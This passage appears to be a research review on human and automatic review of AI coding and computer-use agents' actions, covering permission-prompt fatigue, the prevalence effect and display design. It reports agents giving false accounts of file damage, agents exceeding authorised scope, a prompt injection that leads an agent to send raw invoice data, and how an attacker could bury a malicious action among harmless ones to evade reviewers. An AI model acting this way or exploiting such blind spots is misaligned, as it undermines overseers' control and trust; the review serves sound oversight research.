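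Prescribers who receive more kidney warnings also override a larger share of them. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers who received more than 20 such alerts in three years overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among the rest. Experts judged only 29% of a sample of overrides appropriate. Twenty alerts in three years is about one every two months, which is hardly an overload of kidney alerts. The overrides may instead cause the repeated alerts, because a doctor who overrides an alert and keeps the patient on the drug may see the same alert at the next renewal.

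The override rate can be hard to measure. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many doctors who withdrew an order after an alert later placed the same order again. A log that recorded only the first click would show these alerts as accepted.

In the review by Poly and colleagues, however, all five studies that looked at harm to patients linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

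### Reminders, warnings and blocks

How people respond to an alert also depends on what the software lets them do next. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, analysed 123,914 prescriptions that software had flagged at a Shanghai hospital in 2024. The system used three levels of alert:

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions stopped |
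|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 96.9% |

The 97% figure is weak evidence of doctors' judgement, because the software would not issue the prescription without a revision. The 54% figure is more informative, because doctors could still go ahead if they wrote down a reason. Having to give a reason may make people reconsider, but they may also revise the prescription just because that is easier than writing a reason. The alert levels may also have covered different kinds of mistakes. Across all levels, doctors stopped 68% of prescriptions flagged for dosage or frequency but only 2% of those flagged because the drug didn't suit the diagnosis.

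A rule change at the same hospital shows that adding alerts doesn't necessarily lower the response rate. In April 2024, pharmacists revised the dosage rule for a nasal spray used by children, and by May it was producing about 3,000 alerts a month. The total number of flagged prescriptions was 25% higher in May than in March, but the share that doctors stopped rose from 22% to 40%. Doctors mostly agreed with the new alerts, stopping 85% of the flagged spray prescriptions over the year. If they stopped the same share in May, they stopped about 24% of the other flagged prescriptions, roughly as before. These are totals for the whole hospital, so they don't show how many more alerts any one doctor received.

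### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the most direct test of how people handle an agent's approval prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

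Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Overload or desensitization could explain the decline. The testers may also have learned that the prompts were nearly always harmless, in which case they were responding more to the rarity of harm than to the number of prompts.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the same testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell whether they became worse at recognising danger or just more inclined to approve. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts early in a session, which is about the share of all prompts that Claude Code's users refuse, their d′ would have been about 0.9. If they still refused 3% after 50 prompts, d′ would have fallen to about 0.2, and they could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. But if they refused only 0.5% of harmless prompts by then, d′ would not have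 changed, and a higher threshold for refusing would explain the whole decline.

The results also call for caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and used them to support making automatic review the default. The published account doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If the position wasn't random, the testers who had seen 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest or cared least. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so people working on real projects might do better. The account gives no confidence ratings, so we don't know whether the 910 people who approved the command were sure it was safe or had given it no thought.

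Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and suggests that many users click through reflexively. A high approval rate, like a high override rate, is weak evidence of this, though Anthropic may be right.

By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no to at least some kinds of request. They may reject a plan because they want a different approach, and a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command to list some files, so the higher rate doesn't show that they review plans 13 times as carefully.

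### How the automatic check does on ambiguous requests

In Anthropic's study, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved. It let through 116, and the testers refused only 6 of those, or about 5%. Adding human review after the automatic check would therefore have given little extra protection on commands like these.

The check does much worse when the danger comes from what the user didn't specify. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version on AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in running and maintaining software. The agent carried out 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because more than a third of all actions that changed something never reached the check. The agent made those changes by editing files inside the project. Among the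 actions that reached it, the check missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the tasks in November with newer versions of three products. They then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change, and resubmitted the same actions. The d′ values below are calculated from their counts for the original requests.

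| Automatic check | Misses | Wrong blocks | d′ | Misses with limits stated | Wrong blocks with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | 0.2 | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% | −0.2 | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% | −0.3 | 20% | 2% |

On the original requests, none of the three checks could reliably tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones. They had little chance of doing so because 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, but the reference answer allowed it to delete only that user's files. Stating the limits in the request eliminated most of the misses. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no unauthorised actions.

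These results are compatible with Anthropic's because the tests measure different things. An automatic check can detect an obviously destructive command without information about the user's intent, but it lacks other information the user may have, such as whether a colleague's files are off limits. Neither AmPermBench study had people review the same actions, so it is unknown whether users would catch what the checks missed.

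### A model in which more review is less safe

If people catch less as prompts accumulate, sending them every action could do more harm than good. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. A language model scores 125 agent actions for risk, and every action above a chosen score goes to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity, C, and then becomes less reliable with each further review:

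r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 actions, catches half of the dangerous ones by the 50th, and reaches the minimum of 20% at the 65th. Turan then varied the share of actions sent to the reviewer:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if the reviewer sees everything |
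|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything is worse in all three cases because most of the extra actions are harmless, and they use up attention before the reviewer reaches some of the dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. If the reviewer has a capacity of 25 and the policy sends them 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success.

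This result depends on risk scores that can pick out harmless actions, as well as on fatigue. If the scores were useless, danger would be equally common among the actions sent to the reviewer and those held back from review. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would then catch about 41% of all dangerous actions when seeing 64% of the queue, and 48% when seeing all of it, because even a tired reviewer catches some dangerous actions and unreviewed actions always run. An automatic check that performs as the three products did on the original AmPermBench requests would therefore be a poor basis for reducing review.

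Turan chose the fatigue curve without fitting it to data from real people, as the paper states. The curve assumes a more accurate reviewer at the start than Anthropic's testers, who caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The queue is also unusual, because 83 of the 125 actions count as dangerous. If nearly all the actions were harmless, a tired reviewer would have far fewer dangerous ones to miss, but many more actions could safely skip review. The simulation shows that a peak below full review is possible, but not where the peak lies for any real team.

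### Fewer prompts, more approvals

Yan's experiment seems at first to contradict the model. In it, 34 people decided on all 18 of the assistant's actions, while 35 others first set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But when prompted about actions that went beyond the assigned tasks, the people who had set rules approved 66.8% of them, compared with 40.3% among those who saw every action.

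The two percentages come from different sets of decisions. Participants with rules saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask". If someone had ruled out reading private messages, the assistant never asked, so the count left out the most predictable refusals.

This can explain only part of the gap. The rules blocked 31 overreaching actions automatically and let 15 run. Counting the blocked actions as refusals and the 15 that ran as approvals lowers the approval rate to 60%, still far above 40%. Yan also recruited some of the participants with rules later and did not assign them at random, but the gap in blocked actions was at least as large among the people recruited first.

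Something about the rule-based design therefore seems likely to have led people to let more through. The smaller number of prompts may have been responsible, but participants in this group had also spent time writing rules and may have felt that they had already dealt with the risky cases. The experiment compares whole designs, so it can't separate these explanations. It is also a weak test of Turan's model, because 18 prompts would not tire a reviewer with a capacity of 25.

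A third group, of 44 people, allows a cleaner comparison with the group that had 18 prompts. An automatic reviewer let 8 harmless actions run and asked these people about the other 10, including all 7 overreaching ones. Everyone in both groups therefore decided on the same 7 overreaching actions, and no one's rules affected which ones they saw. The third group approved 46.1% of them, compared with 40.3% in the group with 18 prompts. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that removing 8 prompts made people more careful.

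Yan also asked participants how much control they felt they had. Ratings were high in all three groups and did not differ reliably, even though people with rules let more overreaching actions through. Seventeen of the 35 participants approved at least one action that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Such actions came up at a prompt 56 times, and participants approved them 24 times.

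## What changes when harmful actions are rare

The rarity of harm can change how people judge an action, and may partly explain the late misses by Anthropic's testers. Even if a reviewer judges every action exactly as before, a change in the base rate of harm changes how often the reviewer is right, so the reviewer's confidence should change too.

### Confidence and the base rate

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of harmful actions and wrongly rejects 5% of harmless ones. Over 10,000 flagged actions, the results depend heavily on how many are harmful:

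| | 20% harmful | 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions rejected | 1,200 of 2,000 | 60 of 100 |
| Harmless actions rejected | 400 of 8,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Approvals that are right | 7,600 of 8,400 (90.5%) | 9,405 of 9,445 (99.6%) |
| Rejections that are right | 1,200 of 1,600 (75%) | 60 of 555 (10.8%) |

A reviewer who is well calibrated in the 20% queue would report 90.5% confidence after approving and 75% after rejecting. If they reported the same confidence in the 1% queue, they would be underconfident about approvals by 9 percentage points and overconfident about rejections by 64. Pooling approvals and rejections would again hide both errors, because average confidence of 89.6% and accuracy of 94.7% look like mild underconfidence. Moving from the 1% queue to the 20% queue is more dangerous, because a reviewer used to the 1% queue would be almost certain of every approval, when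 nearly one in ten would let a harmful action run.

The adjustment is easy to calculate with odds. If p is the base rate, and H and F are the shares of harmful and harmless actions that the reviewer rejects, then

Odds that a rejection is right = [p / (1 − p)] × (H / F)

Odds that an approval is right = [(1 − p) / p] × [(1 − F) / (1 − H)]

The reviewer in this example is 12 times as likely to reject a harmful action as a harmless one (H / F = 12), so the odds that a rejection is right are 3 to 1 at a base rate of 20% and 0.12 to 1 at 1%. Going from 20% to 1% divides the odds by about 25 whatever the reviewer's ability, as long as H and F stay the same. Reviewers can correct for this change only if they know both base rates.

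Even so, the rejections in the 1% queue are worthwhile if a miss is more than about eight times as bad as a false rejection, because reviewers stop 60 harmful actions while making 495 false rejections.

H and F may change, however. By the rule for the best threshold, a reviewer should demand more evidence of harm when harm is rarer. This reviewer's β is about 3.7, which suits someone who considers the two kinds of error about equally bad when the base rate is 20%. With the same priorities and the same d′, that person should raise β to about 93 in the 1% queue. They would then reject only about 12 actions, 8 of them harmful. Roughly two thirds of their rejections would be right, so "75%" would no longer be far off, but 92 of the 100 harmful actions would run. Someone who considers a miss 26 times as bad as a false rejection should keep β at about 3.7.

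### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. Misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). This result does not show how people's confidence changed.

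Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 specialist radiologists over nine months. They added the cases slowly enough that the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session, knowing they were in a study. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the session.

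The clinic and the session differed in more than the base rate. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they think a real patient is involved. That seems reasonable, although people may also read more carefully when they know someone is checking. The study didn't record the radiologists' confidence, so we don't know whether they felt less sure about the cancers they missed.

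Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite similar findings for airport screeners and for cytologists, who look for cancer in cell samples. Training doesn't seem to help much.

How often each kind of target appears may matter as well as the overall base rate. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) used data from a game where players looked for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, which probably explains some of the gap. Similarly, if 1% of the agent actions that reviewers see are harmful, most of those could be careless deletions, with a leaked password appearing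 once in several thousand prompts.

Merely telling experts to expect more abnormal cases has a weaker effect. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, radiologists were told before each viewing to expect a different number of abnormal images. When they expected more, they looked at each image longer, but their accuracy did not measurably change. The numbers differed only modestly, such as 9 versus 15, so the study doesn't rule out an effect of real rarity.

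There is a little evidence on how rarity affects confidence. Reed, Chow and colleagues (2014), in *Can prevalence expectations drive radiologists' behavior?*, found that one of three groups gave normal images higher average confidence ratings when the group expected more abnormal images. Evans and colleagues mention an earlier laboratory study in which rarity shifted radiologists' confidence ratings. But radiologists in such studies usually rate how sure they are that something is abnormal, so a higher rating for a normal image may mean more suspicion, not more certainty of being right. Neither result shows whether confidence matched accuracy.

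### Why people miss rare targets

People seem to miss more targets when targets are rare mainly because their threshold for reporting one rises. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared the same kind of search under two conditions, one with targets in 1% to 30% of trials and the other with targets in 40% to 60%. Thresholds were on average 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, and they rose about as much for professionals as for novices. Detection ability did not differ reliably (0.13 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37).

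The true shift may be smaller than 1.80. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data. In most of the rare-target conditions, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, so there is little evidence for base rates below 1%. The meta-analysis covers d′ and thresholds but not confidence.

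Detection ability may still fall in some professional tasks. The error rates in the mammography study imply a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session, along with a higher threshold in the clinic. The study had only 50 cases of each kind, so the drop in d′ could be due to chance.

People also stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which people looked at fewer objects and answered "absent" faster when targets were rare. Stopping early can reduce both correct detections and false alarms, so it may look like a higher threshold in studies that record only the final answers. A reviewer who approves a long shell command after reading only the first half has stopped early, whatever their threshold.

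*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention, based on a study of 60 people searching for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. Habit can also contribute. Chen and Howe describe simple searches in which people pressed "absent" automatically, and in which the prevalence effect disappeared once they could correct their answers. Being able to correct answers didn't help in harder searches. An undo button might therefore help a reviewer who clicked "approve" by reflex, but not one who misjudged the command.

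Reviewers of agents may not raise their threshold in the same way. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, perhaps because people learn how rare targets are from a long run of confirmed "absent" answers. Reviewers of agents seldom get such confirmation. In some tasks where people sort items one at a time without feedback, the shift reverses, and people start to count borderline items as targets when clear examples become rare. Deciding on a single command may be more like sorting than like searching a picture. If so, rare harm could lead to more false rejections instead of more misses, though the low detection rate among Anthropic's testers suggests otherwise for obviously dangerous commands.

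### An experiment with rare cancer cells

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested ways to counter the prevalence effect. People looked at images of white blood cells and decided whether each showed a blast, which the instructions described as a cancerous cell. Calling a blast normal was a miss, and calling a normal cell a blast was a false alarm, equivalent to a false rejection.

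In two re-analysed experiments, students knew what share of the images were blasts. When the share was 10%, students missed 51.1% of the blasts, and majority votes by seven students missed slightly more. If each of three people is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below 0.5. Adding reviewers who share the same bias can therefore make misses more common.

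The main experiment took place on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests for small cash prizes. The 290 participants each labelled at least 200 images, with no time limit. About two thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of these showed blasts. For the rest, participants saw the correct answer after responding, and their responses to these images decided the prizes. Epping and colleagues varied the share of blasts among these feedback images (20% or 50%) and the form of the answer (yes or no, or a probability set with a slider). Each of the four conditions had between 67 and 75 participants.

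Raising the share of blasts among the feedback images to 50% increased their share of all the images a person saw from 20% to about 30%. On the images without feedback, misses fell and false alarms rose, so the two error rates became much closer. The study reports these rates but not d′, so it's unclear whether people recognised blasts better or were just more willing to report them.

Asking for probabilities made little difference to individual error rates, but it helped when the researchers averaged nine people's answers. With 20% blasts in the feedback, averaging probabilities led to far fewer missed blasts than averaging yes-or-no answers.

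The researchers then recalibrated the probabilities with this formula:

ln[f / (1 − f)] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

Here p is the stated probability of a blast and f is the corrected one. The number α stretches or compresses the probabilities, and β (unrelated to the β of signal detection) moves them all up or down. The researchers chose α and β to fit the answers on the feedback images, first for each person and then for the averages of nine people. The results with 20% blasts in the feedback were:

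| Labels | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes or no or a probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, recalibrated | About 58% | About 3% |
| Nine people, yes or no | 28% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, each recalibrated | About 55% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, each recalibrated, then the average recalibrated | About 9% | About 3% |

Recalibrating individuals made misses much more common. Epping and colleagues suggest that corrections based on one person's answers can be unstable and can overcorrect when blasts are rare. The 50% cut-off probably contributed, because any lower figure counted as "not a blast". If only one image in five shows a blast, a calibrated probability for a doubtful image may well be 30% or 40%. The same could happen with agents if software turned a reviewer's calibrated "30% chance of harm" into an approval. A team that considers a miss nine times as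 bad as a false rejection should reject anything with more than a 10% chance of harm.

Recalibrating the averages worked because averaging had made them far too low. Among images with an average between 29% and 43%, about 75% were blasts. When the base rate is 20%, someone who says "35%" has seen some evidence of a blast. If nine people with independent evidence all say "35%", the combined probability is above 99%, but their average is still 35%. Real judgements are not fully independent, so the right figure is lower, but averaging doesn't count agreement as extra evidence.

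These recalibrated averages were also the best calibrated, whatever the share of blasts in the feedback. The researchers measured calibration only for the averaged labels and for image classifiers trained on them, so the experiment doesn't show how well calibrated each person was. Few teams could ask nine people about every agent command. For a single reviewer, the individual correction reduced false alarms but would have let more harm through at a 50% cut-off.

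### How planted test cases change the queue

On DiagnosUs, the researchers deliberately used images with known answers to change people's behaviour. An organisation that plants harmful actions only to measure its reviewers may change their behaviour unintentionally. If 1% of real actions are harmful and one prompt in 50 is a planted harmful action, the base rate in the queue rises to about 3%. If only 0.1% of real actions are harmful, it rises to about 2.1%, which is 21 times the real rate. Planting therefore distorts the base rate most when harmful actions are rarest, which is also when ordinary records contain the fewest of them to learn from.

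If reviewers shifted their threshold in step with the base rate, the reviewer who catches 60% of harmful actions at a base rate of 1% would catch about 80% at 3%, but would wrongly reject about 15% of harmless actions instead of 5%. Real reviewers may adjust less, or more slowly.

Planted cases can help people find more real targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter among similar ones. Real targets appeared in 10% of 250 trials. When the researchers mixed in 50 more trials that always contained a target and gave feedback, students found more of the real targets. False alarms did not rise noticeably, but they were so rare that a small increase would have been hard to detect.

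The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In another experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. When all the planted targets were of one kind, students found more real targets of that kind but no more of the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked at about as many letters as before but started with those that resembled the target they had seen most often in the planted trials, which may explain the difference. A test made up of dangerous deletions might likewise make reviewers better at catching deletions but no better at catching leaked passwords. Their score on the test would then overstate how much other harm they catch.

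Chen and Howe's results are less encouraging. They used simulated mammograms to compare two screening methods with similar workloads. In one, two people read every image. In the other, one person read each image, and planted targets raised the base rate from 4% to 44%. Participants knew that targets had been planted and why. With the more realistic images, planting probably increased detections, but the false alarm rate nearly tripled to about 20%, and d′ was no higher. Since the two methods also differed in the number of readers, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of planting.

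Whether this effect distorts the measured miss rate depends on how long the organisation keeps planting cases. If it plants them permanently, and reviewers can't tell them from real ones, the miss rate reflects how reviewers actually work, including any extra vigilance the planted cases cause. If it stops after a month, the result may describe only that month. Chen and Howe cite evidence that the effect of a burst of frequent targets fades within a few dozen trials.

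Planting very few cases keeps the distortion small, as in the mammography study. But each radiologist in that study saw only about eight of the 100 test cases, far too few to score anyone individually. Epping and colleagues recommend using one set of cases for measurement, with the same base rate as the real work, and a separate set for feedback, which can contain more targets. For agents, a measurement set with a 1% base rate needs 99 harmless actions for every harmful one. Ordinary prompts can supply most of the harmless actions if someone establishes their reference answers.

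Planted cases can distort confidence even if they leave decisions unchanged. With one planted harmful action in every 50 prompts and a real base rate of 1%, the reviewer who rejects 60% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones would be right in about 27% of all rejections. If planted cases are excluded, the figure is still 10.8%. A reviewer who learned from the whole queue to be 27% confident in each rejection would look perfectly calibrated on that queue but be overconfident by 16 points about real actions. Neither Chen and Howe nor Becker and colleagues asked participants in the letter searches described here how sure they were, so these experiments don't show whether people's confidence follows the planted base rate or the real one.

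## How explanations and action records affect review

An organisation has little control over how often its agents attempt something harmful, but it can choose what reviewers see when that happens. For the ".tmp" deletion, the prompt could contain any of these:

| Display | What the developer might see |
|---|---|
| Raw command | `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete` |
| Predicted effects | The 14 files that the command would delete, with their sizes and dates |
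| Step-by-step record | Everything the agent has done so far, including the step that saved measurements as `run7.tmp` |
| Summary | "The build is finished, and the next step removes temporary files" |
| Requirements and assumptions | Requirement: keep all source files. Assumption: nobody needs the ".tmp" files |
| Reason for the flag | "This command deletes files permanently" |

Some of this content can come from software that observes the files directly, and some from a model describing its own work. A prompt could also include an AI's confidence score, which helps if the score is higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones.

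### Commands that hide their effects

User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in the other 25 the prompts were uninformative.

In one example, a user asks Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file outside the project folder. The approval prompt shows a shell script that checks whether the file exists, edits it and searches it for both the old word and the new one. The user has to work out from the script that one word in one file will change. One of the options would also let Codex reuse the editing command without asking.

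Short commands can be harder to judge than long ones. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. `cargo build`, which compiles a Rust program, can also run scripts from the project's dependencies. Zhong and colleagues describe a case in which such a script reads the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers. A harmless build and a malicious one produce the same approval prompt, so a reviewer who sees only the prompt will be equally confident about both. That reviewer could be well calibrated over hundreds of builds and still have no confidence discrimination.

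The agent's own account of an action is a poor substitute for seeing the effects. Where the agent's reaction to the damage was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. The cases come from public complaints, so these percentages may not apply to agents' mistakes in general. The reports also can't show how often an uninformative prompt leads to harm, because nobody counted the prompts that caused none.

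Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user commits them and can list those changes. After one malicious script, the list shows a new key in the file that controls who can log in, a deleted audit log and a replaced startup file. A reviewer could find these changes alarming without understanding the script. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could inspect their changes undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes seemed to the agent to fit the task, and it is unknown whether a person reading the list would have caught them.

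### From a description to a consequence

A list of changed files doesn't help a reviewer when the danger comes from how an earlier step produced one of them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A supplier's note contains malicious instructions, and the agent follows them by saving the individual invoice rows in a file called `report.csv`. It then asks for permission to send this file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

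In the accompanying experiment, 80 unpaid volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions, half of them harmful. Everyone used one of four displays:

- a short description of the action
- the exact details, such as the file and the recipient
- those details plus the user's original instruction and a log of every step in order
- the same facts as the log display, with the relevant ones joined into a statement of the consequence

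For the invoices, the last display stated that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It left the reviewer to decide whether this broke the user's instruction. The d′ and threshold values below come from the pooled counts:

| Display | Misses | False rejections | d′ | Threshold | Median time | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 0.75 | 16 s | 0.210 |
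| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 0.56 | 23 s | 0.187 |
| Log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 0.35 | 39 s | 0.164 |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 0.19 | 33 s | 0.143 |

When displays showed more information, people became better at recognising harmful actions and also more willing to reject actions. If the only change had been this greater willingness to reject, misses would have fallen from 55% to about 33%, and false rejections would have risen to about 21%. That willingness alone therefore can't explain the improvement.

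About three quarters of the drop in misses came from adding facts and the rest from organising them, though the benefit of organising them is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between tasks, the consequence statement reduced misses by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers had 7 misses out of 30 with each display.

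The paper also describes confidence as better calibrated with the consequence statement, because the Brier score was lower. Most of that difference reflects more correct decisions. Between the log and the consequence statement, the score's uncertainty term, which depends only on the share of correct decisions, falls from 0.174 to 0.155. That accounts for 0.019 of the 0.021 improvement. Across all four displays, the term accounts for 0.061 of 0.067. The scores therefore provide little evidence that people's confidence matched their decisions any better.

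The extra false rejections would matter more where harm is rare. If 10 of 1,000 actions were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, reviewers using the consequence display would stop about 8 harmful actions instead of 4 or 5, but would also wrongly reject about 140 harmless ones instead of 82.

All the consequence statements in the experiment were correct, which a working product couldn't guarantee. In separate tests, the monitoring software that would supply these statements detected 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. When records were incomplete, the software detected only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps.

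### Three studies of a computer-use agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and runs code. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked its work with the standard display, a long record of plans, actions and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of those participants noticed. The record could also be wrong. One participant ordering food read that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained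 only two.

Participants found the record long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A citation display gave a short justification of the answer with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests. Participants used these displays to judge answers the agent had already produced.

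| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 s |

The percentages for wrong answers work out to 9, 12 and 15 caught out of 23. Each display was also used with different tasks, so the errors in the specification tasks may have been easier to spot. The reasons participants gave may be more informative than the ranking. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One explained, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But an agent can go to the right website, follow sensible steps and still misread the price.

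For the third study, the researchers made a new display that combined the full record with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, highlighted evidence, and links between them. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the standard record and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong. In the table, g is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

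| Outcome | Standard record | New display | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display only because participants rejected no right answers with it, compared with two with the standard record.

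Participants' confidence was also a worse guide to whether their approvals were correct with the new display. With the standard record, their confidence averaged 5.05 when they accepted a correct answer and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one. With the new display, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82. Rechecking the least confident approvals would probably have found errors with the standard record, but not with the new display.

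Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the checklist's column of green ticks could have raised confidence. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick.

#### How much 12 people can show

A study of twelve people can show that a display is confusing, and their comments can suggest why, but the sample is too small to establish how many errors the display helps reviewers catch. With 24 wrong answers per display, a catch rate of 54% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Reliably detecting an improvement from 54% to 64% would require about 375 wrong answers per display, or nearly 190 participants who each judged two.

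The interval for time includes zero, so even the faster error-finding is uncertain. The confidence result is somewhat stronger, but it compares 11 misses with 11 others, and several must have come from the same people. It is also the only one of several comparisons whose interval excludes zero, and it does so by 0.01. Kaufman and Murali's larger experiment with code assertions makes the result more believable, because incomplete comments also raised confidence there without improving accuracy.

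### Giving a reason for the flag

In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), Calabrese, Neves and colleagues tested whether seeing why a system flagged something helps reviewers. They asked 25 professional moderators at Snapchat to judge 2,400 posts each. For 800 posts, moderators saw only the post. For another 800, they also saw a generic explanation, which gave the policy rule the post supposedly broke. The last 800 came with structured explanations, which highlighted words in the post and labelled them, for example as the target of an insult or as a dehumanising comparison.

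Structured explanations saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post (7.4%), or about 18 minutes over 800 posts, while generic ones had no measurable effect on speed. Nine moderators became significantly faster with the structured explanations and three became slower. All three had started with the structured explanations, when the unfamiliar posts may have slowed everyone down.

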